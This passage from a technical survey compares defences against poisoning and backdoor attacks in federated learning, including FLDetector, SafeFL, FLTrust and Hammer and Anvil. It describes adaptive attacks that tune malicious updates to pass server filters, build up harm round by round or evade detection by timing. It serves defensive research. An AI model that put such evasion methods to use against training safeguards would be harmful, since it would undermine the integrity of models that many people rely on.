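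An honest client trains on the same data every time, so its update should change only because the global model has changed. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use this regularity to forecast updates. They assume for simplicity that an update is the gradient of the loss on all of a client's data. The server then works as follows:

1. It forecasts each client's update. By the Cauchy mean value theorem, client $i$'s gradient in round $t$ is exactly
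$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$
where $w_t$ is the global model and $H_i^t$ is the average curvature of the client's loss between the two models. The server doesn't know this curvature, so it uses one estimate $\hat H^t$ for all clients and forecasts $\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$.
2. It obtains the estimate with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that infers curvature from recent changes. Here these are the changes in the global model and in the aggregated update over the last $N$ rounds.
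3. It measures the distance $\|\hat g_i^t - g_i^t\|$ for each client and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances. The average of this figure over the last $N=10$ rounds is the client's suspicion score.
4. It checks whether the scores fall into more than one cluster, by comparing how tightly they group with how tightly random numbers would. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and labels the group with the higher average malicious.
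5. It removes that group for good and restarts training with the others.

A model with a single parameter $w$ shows what the forecast can detect. Suppose an honest client's loss is $(w-6)^2/2$, so its gradient is $w-6$ and the curvature is 1 everywhere. The global model moves from 0 to 0.5, so the server forecasts each client's next update by adding 0.5 to its last one.

| Client | First update | Forecast | Second update | Gap |
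|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −6 | −5.5 | −5.5 | 0 |
| Honest at first, then reverses its update | −6 | −5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Reverses both updates | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Trains honestly on poisoned data, loss $(w+6)^2/2$ | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The forecast exposes a change in behaviour much more clearly than steady bad behaviour. The last client pulls the model the wrong way, but it matches its forecast perfectly because it follows the training procedure. Real networks are more complicated, because false labels can also change the curvature. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test on CIFAR-10 in which FLDetector still classified 91% of clients correctly when the attackers flipped labels.

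Comparing a client with its own past also has an advantage over using a validation set, because an honest client with unusual data doesn't look suspicious just for sending updates that differ from everyone else's. However, the shared curvature estimate may fit such a client badly.

Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem that clients that reverse every update have a higher expected score than honest ones if the data are IID, the server uses the plain mean and steps are small enough. However, the proof contains a sign error because it treats the attacker's previous update as honest, which is the case in the second row of the table, while the theorem concerns the third. The conclusion is still plausible, because the gap for a client that reverses every update is about twice the change that the curvature predicts. But that gap shrinks as the global model's steps get smaller, so the separation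 is much weaker than the proof suggests.

### How many attackers FLDetector found

In the main experiments, 28% of clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. The server started looking for attackers in round 50 because scores were unstable before then. The table shows the results for 100 clients on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data. The attackers here used ALIE to hide a backdoor.

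| Attack on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | Mean: honest removed | Mean: attackers missed | Median: honest removed | Median: attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (Fang) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 11% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor with a split trigger | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| ALIE | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Detection worked better with the median, probably because attackers distort the aggregated update less and the server can estimate the curvature more accurately. With the median and FLDetector, the three backdoors worked on at most 2.4% of triggered images, compared with more than 91% under the median alone. The untargeted attack cut accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored it to 65.9%.

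If the server takes a plain average after detection, a few missed attackers can still plant a backdoor. On MNIST, FLDetector missed three of the 28 clients that sent enlarged backdoor updates, and the backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered images.

The curvature estimate also affects detection accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler forecast that assumes each client will repeat its last update. On FEMNIST with median aggregation, this version classified 26% of clients correctly under the ALIE attack, compared with 100% for the full method.

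In the adaptive test, the attackers knew the method and tried to keep their updates close to the server's forecast while planting a backdoor. Detection became less accurate as they gave more weight to matching the forecast, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low because the disguised updates did less damage. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since the attackers adapted only the backdoor with enlarged updates, on CIFAR-10 with the median, where detection had been perfect before they adapted. ALIE would have been a harder test because it had already partly evaded FLDetector without being adapted.

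### VERT: learning the forecast

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, replace the curvature formula with a small neural network. Their method, VERT, forecasts client $k$'s next update from its last update and the last global one:

$$\hat g_k^t = f\bigl(A \odot g_k^{t-1} + B \odot g^{t-1}\bigr).$$

The server learns the network $f$ and the weights $A$ and $B$ from the last ten rounds. The symbol $\odot$ means that each parameter has its own weight. The server first compresses the updates to 128 or 256 numbers to save memory. It then admits the $\kappa$ clients whose updates are closest in direction to the forecast.

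VERT is designed for cases where most clients are malicious, since its forecast for a client does not depend directly on the other clients in the same round. With 80% of clients malicious, VERT's best accuracy on MNIST was 58% when the attackers sent random noise and 60% under the MinMax attack, while FLDetector reached about 11% and 10%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, VERT never exceeded 37% under any of the four attacks. The models trained with VERT therefore still learned something, but they were poor.

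Wang and colleagues also claim that the server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, but their settings don't fit this claim. When 80 clients took part and 80% were malicious, the expected number of honest clients was 16, and the server admitted 15. When 90 took part and 90% were malicious, the expected number was nine, and the server admitted eight.

Even random noise matched its forecast with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network learned the noise's general distribution. The compression could also explain the result, because its last step turns every vector into positive numbers that add up to 1, and two such vectors can have a high similarity even if the original updates were unrelated. This may make the margin between honest and malicious clients narrower than it needs to be.

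FLDetector may have failed because attackers made up most of the clients and therefore dominated the updates it uses to estimate curvature. This is more likely than Wang and colleagues' explanation, that FLDetector lacked about 50 clean rounds at the start, because in the original experiments the attackers were active from the first round and detection only began at round 50.

### SafeFL: test examples made from past global models

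SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, returns to testing models by their loss, but the server makes its own examples. It uses the fact that a sequence of global models contains information about the data that produced it:

1. For the first 25 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters, averages only the largest cluster and stores each resulting global model.
2. It creates 100 artificial inputs with labels. It then picks a stored model $w^\alpha$ at random, trains a copy of it on these examples for $\Delta = 15$ steps and calls the result $\hat w$.
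3. It adjusts the inputs and labels to reduce $\|\hat w - w^{\alpha+\Delta}\|^2$, the distance to the global model that the clients actually reached 15 rounds later. It repeats steps 2 and 3 at least 5,000 times. The examples need not look like real images, as long as training on them moves a model in much the same way as training on the clients' data.
4. In every later round, it measures each client's loss on the finished examples. The main version, SafeFL-CL, sorts the losses into clusters and admits the clients in the largest one.

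SafeFL uses the history of the global model. After round 25, the server judges each client in every round without keeping a record of its past behaviour, so it can test a newcomer at once, which FLDetector can't do. But honest models must form the largest cluster in the first 25 rounds, or the artificial examples will reproduce the attackers' training.

In the main tests, 30% of clients were malicious. The published false-positive and false-negative rates match the published accuracy only if the two rates are swapped. In one case, the rates as published would mean that FLDetector rejected every honest client, yet it classified 70% of all clients correctly. The table below swaps the two rates.

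| CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues | FLDetector: correct | FLDetector: honest rejected | SafeFL-CL: correct | SafeFL-CL: honest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65% | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Untargeted (Fang) | 96% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Backdoor with enlarged updates | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Backdoor with a split trigger | 89% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Both backdoors together | 69% | 30% | 98% | 3% |
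| Adaptive attack | 85% | 13% | 95% | 6% |

In Dou and colleagues' tests, FLDetector's most serious failure was without attackers, when it rejected about a third of honest clients on CIFAR-10 and almost half on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues had not reported how often it raises a false alarm in this setting. However, Dou and colleagues ran it differently from Zhang and colleagues, checking clients in every round and ignoring flagged ones for that round only.

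SafeFL-CL also did well against newer backdoors. Under Neurotoxin, it classified 96% of clients correctly, and the backdoor worked on 6% of triggered images, compared with 34% under FLDetector. Under IBA, which largely defeated UBAR's loss test on CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL classified 98% of clients correctly. When each client had data from only three of the ten classes, it classified between 92% and 99% of clients correctly across six attacks.

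These results depend on the clustering method. Dou and colleagues used k-means in the first 25 rounds and mean-shift for the losses. Using mean-shift for both lowered detection accuracy to between 72% and 83%. They compared these combinations on the same attacks they used for the main results, so the combination they chose may do less well against other attacks.

A second version, SafeFL-ML, admits only clients with a loss at or below the median. The rule as described can't produce the reported results. With 30 malicious clients among 100, the server would reject about 50 clients, at least 20 of them honest. That is at least 29% of the 70 honest clients, but the published figures imply 13% or less on CIFAR-10. With no attackers, the server would reject about half of all clients, but Dou and colleagues report 6%.

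The artificial examples are harder to keep secret than a validation set. The server sends the global models to the clients, so an attacker who took part in the first 25 rounds could use the same procedure to generate its own examples. Random choices would make them differ from the server's, but they should affect training similarly. In the adaptive test, the attackers knew all clients' models and the aggregation rule, but Dou and colleagues do not say whether the attackers also had the artificial examples. An obvious next test would be an attacker that trains its model to have a low loss on examples it generated itself.

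### Watching the losses that clients report

Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose a much cheaper check. Each client reports its average training loss $\ell_i^t$ along with its update, and the server computes the relative change

$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

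where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if its loss jumps by more than an upper threshold. It also flags one whose loss barely moves while still high, since that client may not be training at all. A flagged client keeps a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds and then regains its full weight if nothing else happens.

Under this method, a malicious client can report a plausible loss, such as one that falls by 10% per round (1.00, 0.90, 0.81), while sending any update it chooses. The server never compares the reported loss with the update, and it couldn't recalculate the loss without the client's data. Clients can also report false results in designs where they test one another's updates, but there the server can compare several reports on the same model.

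Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this attack. Their experiment ran for 20 rounds on MNIST digits with five clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client altered its reported loss, which produced the kind of abrupt spikes the server checked for. Accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% with plain averaging.

Even that comparison is hard to interpret. Plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so a false report alone could not have reduced its accuracy to 41%. The malicious client must also have sent harmful updates, or the two runs must have differed in some other way, but the paper describes neither.

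Reducing a client's weight also gives limited protection. If the server reduces a malicious client's weight to 0.1, the client's share of the average falls from 20% to 2.4%. The client can offset this by making its update about eight times as large, unless the server also limits how large updates can be.

### What memory adds to a whitelist

Averaging a client's scores over several rounds makes a weak but persistent attack easier to detect. Suppose honest clients' forecast gaps average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 that is independent from round to round. In a single round, an attacker with a gap of 1.5 is only one standard deviation above the honest average. Over ten rounds, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.16, so the same attacker is 3.2 standard deviations above it.

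Averaging can instead hide an attack that lasts one round. A gap of 5 is eight standard deviations above the honest average in that round. Averaged with nine normal rounds, it raises the attacker's score to only 1.4, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the honest ten-round average. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* showed that a single round can be enough to plant a backdoor, so a server that relies on averages alone could miss a serious attack.

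Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector against attackers who took long breaks. On MNIST, 28 malicious clients behaved honestly until round 50, then alternated between 50 rounds of attack and 50 rounds of honest training. Their scores rose quickly when an attack began, and FLDetector detected them around round 60. When an attack stopped, their scores fell back to the honest level. The experiment did not include attacks lasting only one or two rounds.

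The short window also limits how much trust a client can build up, because a client with a thousand good rounds is trusted no more than one with ten. If the server rates conduct from 0 to 1 and averages all past rounds, a client with 90 perfect rounds can attack for another 90 before its rating falls to 0.5. With a ten-round window, its rating falls to 0.5 after five attacks.

FLDetector removes the clients it flags, and the published algorithm ends as soon as it has flagged anyone. A malicious client may therefore be able to escape detection by behaving honestly until the server has removed some others. It would then face no further check unless the server started the detector again after restarting training.

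Permanent removal also makes mistakes more harmful. If a test wrongly flags each honest client in 1% of rounds, independently each time, a per-round whitelist loses 1% of each honest client's updates, while a server that removes flagged clients permanently would lose 63% of its honest clients within 100 rounds. It would probably remove those with unusual data first.

Dou and colleagues give this as their reason for ignoring a flagged client for only one round. But their approach gives every attacker a new chance in the next round. Under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, SafeFL-CL missed about 3% of malicious clients per round. If the misses were independent, a given attacker would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 100 rounds. Getting through once hardly matters for an attack that has to poison the model continually, but it could matter for a backdoor.

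Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) argue in *FLARE* that fixed exclusion shuts out honest clients with temporary faults, while per-round filters miss attackers who behave well before attacking. Their server gives each client a reputation based on its performance, its statistical similarity to other clients and its behaviour over time. The server gives clients with middling reputations less weight in the average and ignores only the least trusted. Clients can recover their reputations, which helps honest clients after a fault but also lets attackers regain influence.

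To test this, Younesi and colleagues designed an attack that mixes honest gradients with a small, persistent drift, meant to be undetectable in any one round. They report up to 16% more robustness than earlier methods across several attacks, with 5% to 30% of 100 clients malicious. Memory should help most against persistent drift, so the result is weaker evidence about rare, sudden attacks.

Judging clients by their history requires them to take part often enough. If the server rarely selects a client, its last update is usually too old for a good forecast. Dou and colleagues found that FLDetector's accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 96% to 75% when the share of clients taking part dropped from 100% to 80%. SafeFL-CL, which keeps no record of individual clients, reached 92% when only 20% took part. A standing whitelist also requires identities that clients can't easily replace.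 Otherwise, when the server removes an attacker's client, the attacker can register a new one with a clean record.

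## Attackers who know the defence: FLTrust and comparative tests

An attacker who knows how a server tests updates can look for the most harmful update that still passes. A filter limits only what it measures, so its protection depends on how much harm an update can do without exceeding the threshold and whether that harm adds up over many rounds.

### The most harm that passes

Fang and colleagues stated the attacker's problem in a general form, which *FLTrust* uses for its own adaptive test. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the server's whole procedure for combining updates, including any filter. If all $n$ clients were honest, the global update would be $g=\mathcal{A}(g_1,\dots,g_n)$. The attacker replaces the updates of the $m$ clients it controls, which changes the result to $g'$, and tries to maximise

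$$s^\top(g-g'),$$

where $s$ contains the sign of each entry of $g$. The value is large if many parameters end up far from where honest training would have taken them, on the wrong side.

With a filter that has a fixed threshold, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max\; H(w') \quad\text{subject to}\quad T(g'_i)\le\tau \;\text{ for every malicious client } i.$$

Here $w'$ is the next global model, $H$ is the harm the attacker wants, $T$ is the quantity the server measures and $\tau$ is the threshold. The filter restricts $H$ only to the extent that $H$ depends on $T$. Suppose the server admits any model whose validation loss is at most 0.02 above that of the current global model. If the loss is convex, averaging the admitted models can raise the validation loss by at most 0.02 in that round. A backdoor that leaves predictions on clean examples unchanged doesn't raise $T$, so the threshold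 doesn't restrict it.

An attacker can use the full allowance of 0.02 every round, because the server compares each model with the latest global model. Honest training reduces the excess loss that builds up. If it removes a tenth of the excess per round while the attack adds 0.02, the excess levels off at 0.2. Late in training, when honest clients might remove only a hundredth per round, it would level off at 2.0. A server can prevent this build-up by comparing models with the lowest loss reached so far, as DTrust does, but it will then reject more honest updates whenever the loss fluctuates.

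Rules that rank clients, such as LFR and Zeno, have no fixed $\tau$, so a malicious update only has to score better than enough of the others. This is easier when honest clients differ more. If honest losses range from 1.0 to 1.3, an update with a loss of 1.8 stands out, but if non-IID data spread them from 1.0 to 2.0, it falls within the honest range.

The developers of BaFFLe, FLShield, SLVR and FLDetector designed the adaptive tests of their own defences. A defence that passes such a test has withstood one attempt to defeat it, and someone else may find a better attack.

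### FLTrust: direction and length

FLTrust, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021, uses a small clean dataset at the server, as Zeno and FedGreed do, but it never measures the loss of a client's model. A round works as follows:

1. The server trains its own copy of the global model on the clean data, just as a client would, and obtains an update $g_0$.
2. It computes the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between each client's update $g_i$ and $g_0$. The client's trust score is $\max(0, c_i)$, so an update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's gets a score of zero.
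3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0,c_j)}\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i.$$

An update's direction is closely related to its effect on the loss. The server's update points roughly in the direction that lowers the loss on the server's own data. Any small enough step less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent also lowers that loss. Zeno++ relies on the same relationship but accepts or rejects each update outright.

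A model with two parameters shows what the rule limits. Suppose the server's update is $(2,0)$ and four clients respond.

- Two honest clients send $(3,4)$ and $(6,-8)$. Both have a trust score of 0.6, and rescaling turns their updates into $(1.2,1.6)$ and $(1.2,-1.6)$.
- A malicious client sends $(-100,0)$. Its score is zero, so the server ignores it.
- Another malicious client sends $(30,40)$. Its score is 0.6, and rescaling turns its update into $(1.2,1.6)$.

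The honest clients alone would produce $(1.2,0)$. With the attackers, the result is $(1.2,0.53)$, so the model moves forward by the same amount but also drifts sideways. If that drift raises the loss on the server's data, the server's next update will point back against it. If the drift affects only inputs that the server's data do not contain, as with a backdoor, the server has no data to correct it with, and the drift can continue round after round.

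The paper also gives a theorem for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the server's data and the clients' data come from one distribution. The distance between the global model $w^t$ and the best model $w^*$ is then at most

$$(1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0-w^*\|+\frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho},\qquad 1-\rho=\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}+24\alpha\Delta_2+2\alpha L,$$

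where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ shrink as the server gets more data.

This bound can't hold for every step size. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it still implies that the distance shrinks by a fixed fraction each round, although the model hardly moves. The square root is the standard factor for $\alpha=\mu/(2L^2)$. At that step size, the last term equals $\mu/L$ and $1-\rho$ always exceeds 1. With $\mu/L=0.1$, for example, $1-\rho$ is at least 1.099, so the bound grows every round and provides no guarantee.

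The averaging formula does give a weaker guarantee that the global update moves along $g_0$ by at least the average of the positive trust scores times the length of $g_0$. Attackers therefore can't reverse the server's own direction, however many there are, but they can slow progress and add drift.

### The adaptive test of FLTrust

In the main tests, 20% of clients were malicious and the server had 100 clean examples with the same distribution as the clients' combined data. The attacker knew every client's update, the aggregation rule and the server's update. The clients' data were non-IID in all the tests below. The activity data came from the phones of 30 people, and CH-MNIST contains images of colorectal tissue.

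| Test error rate | No attack, plain mean | No attack, FLTrust | Adaptive attack, median | Adaptive attack, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Phone activity | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The adaptive attack did no more harm to FLTrust than an older attack aimed at the trimmed mean. The two attacks produced identical error rates on all five datasets, and on MNIST with IID data. The search for adaptive updates started from the older attack's updates, so either no updates were much more harmful or the search was too weak to find them. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

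FLTrust still came close to the accuracy of undefended, unattacked training when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. For non-IID MNIST under adaptive attack, the paper gives inconsistent limits on the share of malicious clients FLTrust can tolerate, 90% in one place and just over 40% in another.

On non-IID MNIST, using the clients' updates through FLTrust gave an error rate of 0.05, compared with 0.21 for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples.

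The class balance of the server's data also matters. In another test, the server drew a growing share of its 100 examples from a single class, where a 10% share means the sample is balanced.

| Test error rate, by share of one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
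| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

At 60% on Fashion-MNIST, the model works almost normally when no one attacks it but fails completely under attack. A company that checked only ordinary accuracy would not notice that its clean dataset was too skewed to protect the model. The adaptive attack was far stronger than the older one, which raised the error to only 0.21. This suggests that the adaptive attack could exploit a weakness when there was one, which makes the good results with balanced data more convincing.

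*FLTrust* cites Fang and colleagues to say that removing updates by validation is ineffective in many cases. Their results were mixed, since LFR failed with Krum but completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean and the median. The paper includes no tests of ERR, LFR or Zeno, so it does not directly compare measuring direction with measuring loss.

### FLTrust in the SoK benchmark

In later tests, FLTrust resisted untargeted poisoning better than backdoors. In the original FLTrust paper, a backdoor attack that enlarged its updates succeeded on at most 3% of triggered examples. That attack depends on the length of its updates, an advantage FLTrust removes by rescaling them. The backdoors that defeated FLTrust in tests by Lavond and colleagues did not depend on length in this way.

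*SoK*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives the broadest comparison, testing 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The data were IID or moderately non-IID, and clients trained for either one step or several passes per round. All clients took part in every round. Some attacks used only the malicious clients' own data, while others also used the honest updates. The table averages results over all the attacks of each kind. DnC finds the main direction in which updates differ and drops the updates furthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise.

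| Average over attacks (%) | Accuracy, untargeted, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted, CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success, MNIST | Targeted attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |

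FLTrust had the highest average accuracy under untargeted attacks on both datasets. On non-IID MNIST with one training step per round, it reached 88.3%, compared with 81.1% for the next-best defence and 66.1% for DnC. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks, mostly backdoors, succeeded almost half the time against FLTrust. When the share of malicious clients on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, average accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 1% with FLTrust and about 35% with Krum.

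These averages understate what an informed attacker could do, because such an attacker would choose the attack that works best against the defence in use. The benchmark included no attack specific to FLTrust, and its Fang attack was the version designed for Krum. Some attacks were also poorly tuned. ALIE reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that its strength needs manual adjustment. In experiments by Molodtsov and colleagues, ALIE reduced the accuracy of Zeno-defended models on CIFAR-10 to the level of random guessing.

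None of the 17 defences tests updates by their loss or error on held-out examples. The benchmark supports the general idea behind such tests, because a server with a representative clean dataset did better against untargeted poisoning than servers that could only compare clients. It can't show how LFR, FedVal or FedGreed would have compared with FLTrust given the same data.

### Hammer and Anvil: attacks fitted to each defence

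In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a separate backdoor attack for each of 13 defences, whereas the benchmark ran the same attacks against every defence. Their attacker knows the defence, all its settings and every honest update before sending its own. They tested the attacks against seven of the defences on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. All seven defences failed, meaning that the backdoor worked on more than half of the triggered images.

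Fenaux and colleagues' theory describes an attack by one number, $\delta$, the expected distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Defences that look for outliers or limit each client's influence work best when $\delta$ is large. Retraining the combined model on clean data works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easy to remove. Either kind of defence alone leaves a range of $\delta$ in which an attack succeeds. They conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no such range, and they tested several first-stage defences, each combined with retraining on 2,000 clean images.

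| First stage | Malicious clients needed, alone | Backdoor success, alone (%) | Malicious clients needed, with retraining | Backdoor success, with retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97.3 | more than 8 | 26.9 |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6 | more than 8 | 13.7 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9 | more than 8 | 35.5 |
| Limit on length | 1 | 90.5 | 4 | 67.9 |
| Median of group means | 2 | 99.8 | 2 | 84.7 |

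Multi-Metrics combines three measures of the distance between updates. Retraining alone failed against a single malicious client, whose attack had a success rate of 87.5%.

Fenaux and colleagues call the first three combinations "undefeated" because the backdoor's success rate stayed below the 50% threshold. With the Multi-Metrics combination, the backdoor worked on more than a third of triggered images, and on 38% when the clients' data were non-IID. Few operators would accept that rate in a system that reads stop signs or medical scans. Accuracy on ordinary images was 75% to 80% with the three combinations, compared with about 85% for plain averaging.

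The combinations also faced an easier test than the single defences. Fenaux and colleagues reused the attacks designed for the first stage, arguing that the best attack against the first stage is also the best against the pair. This follows only if $\delta$ captures everything that matters about an update. But two updates can be equally far from the honest average and still differ in how well their backdoors survive retraining, so an attack designed against both stages might do better.

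This theory does not fit validation-loss filters well. A model can be far from the others and still predict clean examples correctly, so a large $\delta$ does not make a loss filter more likely to reject it. None of the seven defences that Fenaux and colleagues attacked tests loss or error, so their results don't show how many malicious clients it would take to defeat LFR or FedVal. However, these two rules are at least as vulnerable as those seven to a backdoor that preserves clean accuracy.

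MASA, the most similar defence on their list, checks how each model's loss responds to unlearning. They designed an attack on it but did not run it, because they expected it to succeed as their attack on Krum had. Later results for SURA, a more efficient version of MASA, cast some doubt on that expectation, since attackers who knew SURA but lacked the server's test images almost always failed. An attacker can calculate Krum's decision from the updates alone, but a test on private examples also depends on data the attacker does not have.

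### UBAR: a loss test without a server

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha and colleagues, 2026) compares defences that include a rule with a loss test. It covers decentralised networks, where poison can spread from client to client. Guo, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) that under plain averaging, a single malicious client can alter the models of all the others, including those it has no direct link to.

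The UBAR defence has two stages. Each client first shortlists the neighbours whose models are closest to its own. It then measures the loss of the shortlisted models on a sample of its training data and, according to *Basil* (2021), averages those with a lower loss than its own model. The distance stage saves time by reducing the number of models to test, and the loss stage is meant to catch harmful models that are close to honest ones.

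The test examples come from the client's own training data. They are independent of the neighbour being tested, but the client's model has already learned from that data, so an honest neighbour with different data must beat a model that has an advantage. Guo and colleagues assume IID data, which makes this less of a problem. When data differ between clients, the rule can be expected to reject many honest neighbours, and the results of Bouchiha and colleagues are consistent with this.

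The main tests used 20 clients with ten neighbours each, and 15% of the clients were malicious. The attacker knew the aggregation rules and their settings but not the layout of the network. The table compares UBAR with other defences on non-IID traffic-sign data (GTSRB). ABALANCE accepts neighbours within a distance that adjusts from round to round. SPP, like FLAME, was originally a defence for servers.

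| GTSRB, non-IID (%) | Attack success, Neurotoxin | Attack success, A3FL | Attack success, IBA | Lowest honest accuracy under IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 7.3 | 26.1 | 40.2 | 83.0 |
| ABALANCE | 9.5 | 7.4 | 37.0 | 92.9 |
| SPP | 6.4 | 4.7 | 39.7 | 93.3 |
| FLAME | 6.4 | 36.4 | 67.9 | 93.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.5 | 39.0 | 66.4 | 94.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.3 | 85.1 | 84.1 | 92.2 |

In tests by Bouchiha and colleagues, ABALANCE, UBAR and SPP kept the success rate of the strongest attack, IBA, below 50%. The researchers write that only ABALANCE and UBAR did so, but in their figures SPP had a slightly lower attack success rate than UBAR and accuracy ten points higher. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 67% of the time against each of the 13 defences.

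UBAR did better in a test of six network layouts that used phone-sensor data and the weaker Neurotoxin attack. Only UBAR and ABALANCE suppressed the backdoor in all six, within six rounds at most. UBAR's distance stage may account for much of this result. Bouchiha and colleagues say the loss stage helps little against targeted backdoors, because poisoned and honest models have similar losses on clean data. This agrees with the earlier evidence on clean validation sets, but they did not run UBAR without its loss stage, so the contribution of each stage remains unknown.

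Small differences between the defences mean little because results varied between tests. In a separate series on traffic signs with the A3FL attack, UBAR and SPP both had attack success rates between 36% and 46%, although SPP's rate in the main test was 4.7%. The attacks also made limited use of what the attacker knew, since A3FL and IBA optimise their triggers but were not designed to pass UBAR's two stages. The comparison leaves out FLTrust and similar methods because a decentralised network has no server to hold the clean data they need.

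### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that realistic shares of malicious clients are so small that simple defences that need little computation, such as limiting the length of updates, are usually enough. Fenaux and colleagues broke that defence with a single malicious client, but they studied a very different situation, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

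One client in 20 is 5% of the federation, which would be 50 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. Fenaux and colleagues also let their attacker take part in every round and read all the honest updates first. If one client in 10,000 were malicious and the server drew 20 clients at random per round, an attacker would appear in about one round in 500. Honest training in the other rounds could weaken whatever the attacker had planted.

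Fenaux and colleagues defend their assumptions by comparison with cryptography, where designers assume a nearly all-knowing opponent because a system that survives one will also survive weaker ones. Surviving the strongest attacker is good evidence that a defence is safe, but a defence that loses to an attacker who reads every honest update may still stop one who can't. Rejecting every defence that fails the strictest test would also leave a server operator with almost none to use.

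Malicious clients may not always be rare. *FLTrust* notes that an attacker can add fake clients to the system, and Guo and colleagues point to Mirai, malware that took over large numbers of connected devices. The difficulty of controlling 5% of a federation then depends on how hard it is to register clients or infect a common type of device, which can be far easier than compromising millions of separate phones.

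*SoK* objects that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only small numbers of malicious clients. The objection is fair, but *SoK* describes their work inconsistently. They tested both model and data poisoning, yet its text says they evaluated only model poisoning and its comparison table lists only data poisoning.

### Evidence from deployed systems

*FLTrust* names MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project with more than ten pharmaceutical companies, as a deployment of federated learning, along with the systems at Google and WeBank. It does not describe a poisoning filter in use in any of them. It reports that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create data for next-word prediction, and presents this as a practical source of a clean dataset. But employees of one company may write quite differently from the keyboard's users, and the tests with skewed server data show how much that could matter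 under attack.

All the comparative results above come from simulations in which researchers divide a public dataset among clients and know which are malicious. A real operator doesn't know this, so it can't measure how many attackers its filter misses or how many honest clients it rejects.

Another approach checks the training process instead of its result. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a prototype built on Raspberry Pi computers. A protected part of the client's processor records which steps the training program executes and how it uses important values such as gradients, then signs the record. The server accepts the update only if the record matches the expected procedure. An honest client with unusual data passes, because the server does not compare its update with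 those of other clients.

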